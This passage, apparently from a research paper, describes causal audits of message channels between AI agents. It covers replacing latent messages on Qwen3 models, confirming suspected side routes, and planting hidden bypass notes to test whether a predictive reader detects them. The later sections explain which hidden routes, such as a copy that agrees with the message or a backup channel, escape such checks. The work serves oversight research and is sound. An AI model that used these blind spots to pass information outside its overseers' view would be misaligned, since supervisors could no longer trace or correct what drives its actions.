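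### The causal audit of latent channels

The comparisons that Zhang and Emu made in July 2026 show why replacing an internal state is more informative than removing it. They audited LatentMAS on two sizes of the model Qwen3, using three sets of problems: GSM8K, the harder competition mathematics of MATH-500, and the science questions of ARC-C. They intercepted the sender's internal state just before it entered the receiver and kept the receiver's prompt, model and settings fixed. The receiver then worked under four conditions:

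- no message
- a message that the sender had produced for a different problem in the same set, of about the same length
- a message that the receiver had produced for itself, with the same amount of computation
- the sender's message for the problem in question

Comparing these conditions gave four of the audit's five measurements. The other, positive signalling, examines the message itself.

| Measurement | What Zhang and Emu compared | What it can show |
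|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the sender's own answer was right | Whether the message contains this information about the sender |
| Positive listening | The receiver's output probabilities with the right message and with none | Whether the presence of a message affects the receiver |
| Causal influence of communication | Its output probabilities with the right message and with one from another problem | Whether it matters which message the receiver gets |
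| Content-attributable gain | Its accuracy in those same two conditions | Whether content about this problem helps |
| Self-substitution gap | Its accuracy with the sender's message and with its own | Whether having a separate sender helps |

The overall effect of a message on accuracy is the sum of two parts. If U is the receiver's accuracy in each condition, then

U(right) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(right) − U(other)]

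The first bracket is the effect of getting a message from the wrong problem, and the second is the content-attributable gain. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Problems | Model | Overall effect | Effect of a message from another problem | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
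| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-C | Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-C | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, the two parts had opposite signs, so the overall effect was small for both models. On MATH-500, both models improved considerably, but most of the larger model's improvement also appeared with a message about a different problem. An experimenter who saw only the 10-point gain might have attributed all of it to the sender's work on the problem.

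The self-substitution gap compares the receiver's score with the sender's message to its score with a message it wrote itself. On GSM8K, the smaller model did 2 points better with its own message, although this difference could be due to chance. Content about the problem was useful there, but the receiver could apparently produce it alone. On MATH-500, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own (95 per cent interval 2.5 to 20). The sender's message also improved its score by 10 points over no message, so its own message gave no gain, while a message about a different problem gave a gain of 8 points. Zhang and Emu don't explain this pattern, which comes from a single run of 40 problems, where 10 points is four problems.

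The other samples were also small, with at most 100 different problems for each model. Several intervals, including all those for ARC-C, contained zero. Zhang and Emu had decided to treat effects within 1 point of zero as negligible, but their intervals for the content-attributable gain and the self-substitution gap were too wide to show that any effect was that small.

Changes in the receiver's output probabilities did not reliably indicate changes in accuracy. Some runs on MATH-500 gained accuracy even though the message hardly changed the probabilities for the first token of the answer. On GSM8K and ARC-C, large changes in those probabilities did not guarantee a gain.

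Zhang and Emu also specified checks on the procedure itself. If the experimenter masks the message, it must make no difference which message the receiver was given. Replacing the wrong message with the right one must reduce the difference between the two conditions to exactly zero, and restoring every component of the right message must restore its full effect. The message must also be the only path between the agents that changes. The audit can show how the receiver uses a known channel, but it doesn't search for unknown ones.

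### Confirming a suspected route

An experimenter who suspects a particular source can hold the message fixed and change only that source. Let B be the suspected source, such as a note in a shared folder. The comparison is between

p(a | m, x, b) and p(a | m, x, b′)

where b is the original note and b′ is a replacement. It resembles the test for a necessary message, except that the message now stays the same. The experimenter has to replay the stored message, because a planner that could also see the new note might write something different.

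Suppose the experimenter replays 100 exchanges twice each, once with the original note and once with a note naming another file. The executor's action differs in 30 pairs. In 100 further pairs, both runs use the original note, and the action still differs in 5 because the executor varies between runs. Changing the note therefore accounts for about 25 percentage points of the difference. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 points, so this effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

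Counting changed pairs can miss a real effect if the executor is very variable. Suppose it edits a file half of the time with the original note and 90 per cent of the time with the replacement. Two runs with the original note differ half of the time. A run with each note also differs half of the time:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

The experimenter would find no excess of changed pairs, even though the note raised the probability of an edit by 40 percentage points. Comparing how often each action occurs under each note would reveal the effect.

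The replacement should be as ordinary as the original. Deleting the note could cause an error message, and the executor might respond to the error instead of to the missing information. The right change depends on the route.

| Suspected route | What to change while the message stays fixed |
|---|---|
| Shared file or memory | Replace the entry with a similar one that points to another action |
| Trace in the environment | Replay the exchange in a copy of the environment where the other agent did something else |
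| Earlier conversation | Replace the history with one in which the same phrase referred to something else |
| Internal state | Replace it with a state the sender produced for another problem |
| Common training, as an alternative explanation | Change what the sender privately plans to do, and check that the receiver's action stays the same |

The receiver may have used a source even if changing that source has no effect. For example, the same file name could be in both a shared note and the executor's memory, and either would be enough. To test for this, the experimenter should change both together as well as each alone.

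### Planting a bypass

A small prediction gap is reassuring only if the test could have detected a bypass. The experimenter can check this by planting a bypass in a random sample of exchanges. They put a note in a folder outside the executor's declared local view and make sure the executor will read it. The reader doesn't know about the note.

Suppose there are two files, and the executor normally edits the one named in the message 90 per cent of the time. A reader who always predicts that file matches the ceiling of 90 per cent, so the prediction gap is zero. The experimenter then plants a note naming the other file in 30 per cent of the exchanges, and in those the executor follows the note 90 per cent of the time. The reader's score falls to

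0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66%

A predictor that also had the notes would still be right 90 per cent of the time, so the gap has grown to 24 points. If the gap does not grow, the experimenter should first confirm, with the message held fixed, that the note changed the executor's actions. If the note did change them, the test failed to detect a real bypass, and an earlier result of "no gap" is weak evidence that there was none.

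Planting weaker bypasses shows how small an effect the test can detect. If only 5 per cent of exchanges contain a note, the reader's score falls to 86 per cent and the gap is 4 points. With 400 exchanges, the margin of error on the reader's score alone is about 3.4 points, so the experimenter could only just detect this bypass and would probably miss a rarer one.

### A bypass that agrees with the message

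A planted note that repeats the planner's message would not produce a gap at all. Suppose a memory service copies every message into a shared folder, and the executor reads only the copy. The reader sees "edit deletion.py" and predicts the action correctly every time. Because the copy contains nothing that the message doesn't,

I(A;B|M,X) = 0

where B is the copy. This holds even though the copy alone determines what the executor does. No number of additional predictions would reveal it.

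The copy still matters to a supervisor who wants to intervene, because once the service has made it, changing the message has no effect on the executor. The same is true when the executor's bug report already names the file.

Replaying the exchange with a different copy would expose this route, since the executor would follow the copy and ignore the message. A copy used only as a backup is harder to find. If the executor turns to it only when no message arrives, changing the copy has no effect while the message is present, so the experimenter would have to remove the message and then change the copy. A perfect score from the reader doesn't show that either experiment is needed, so an experimenter who wants to rule out such routes has to list the places where copies could exist and test them even when the score is perfect.
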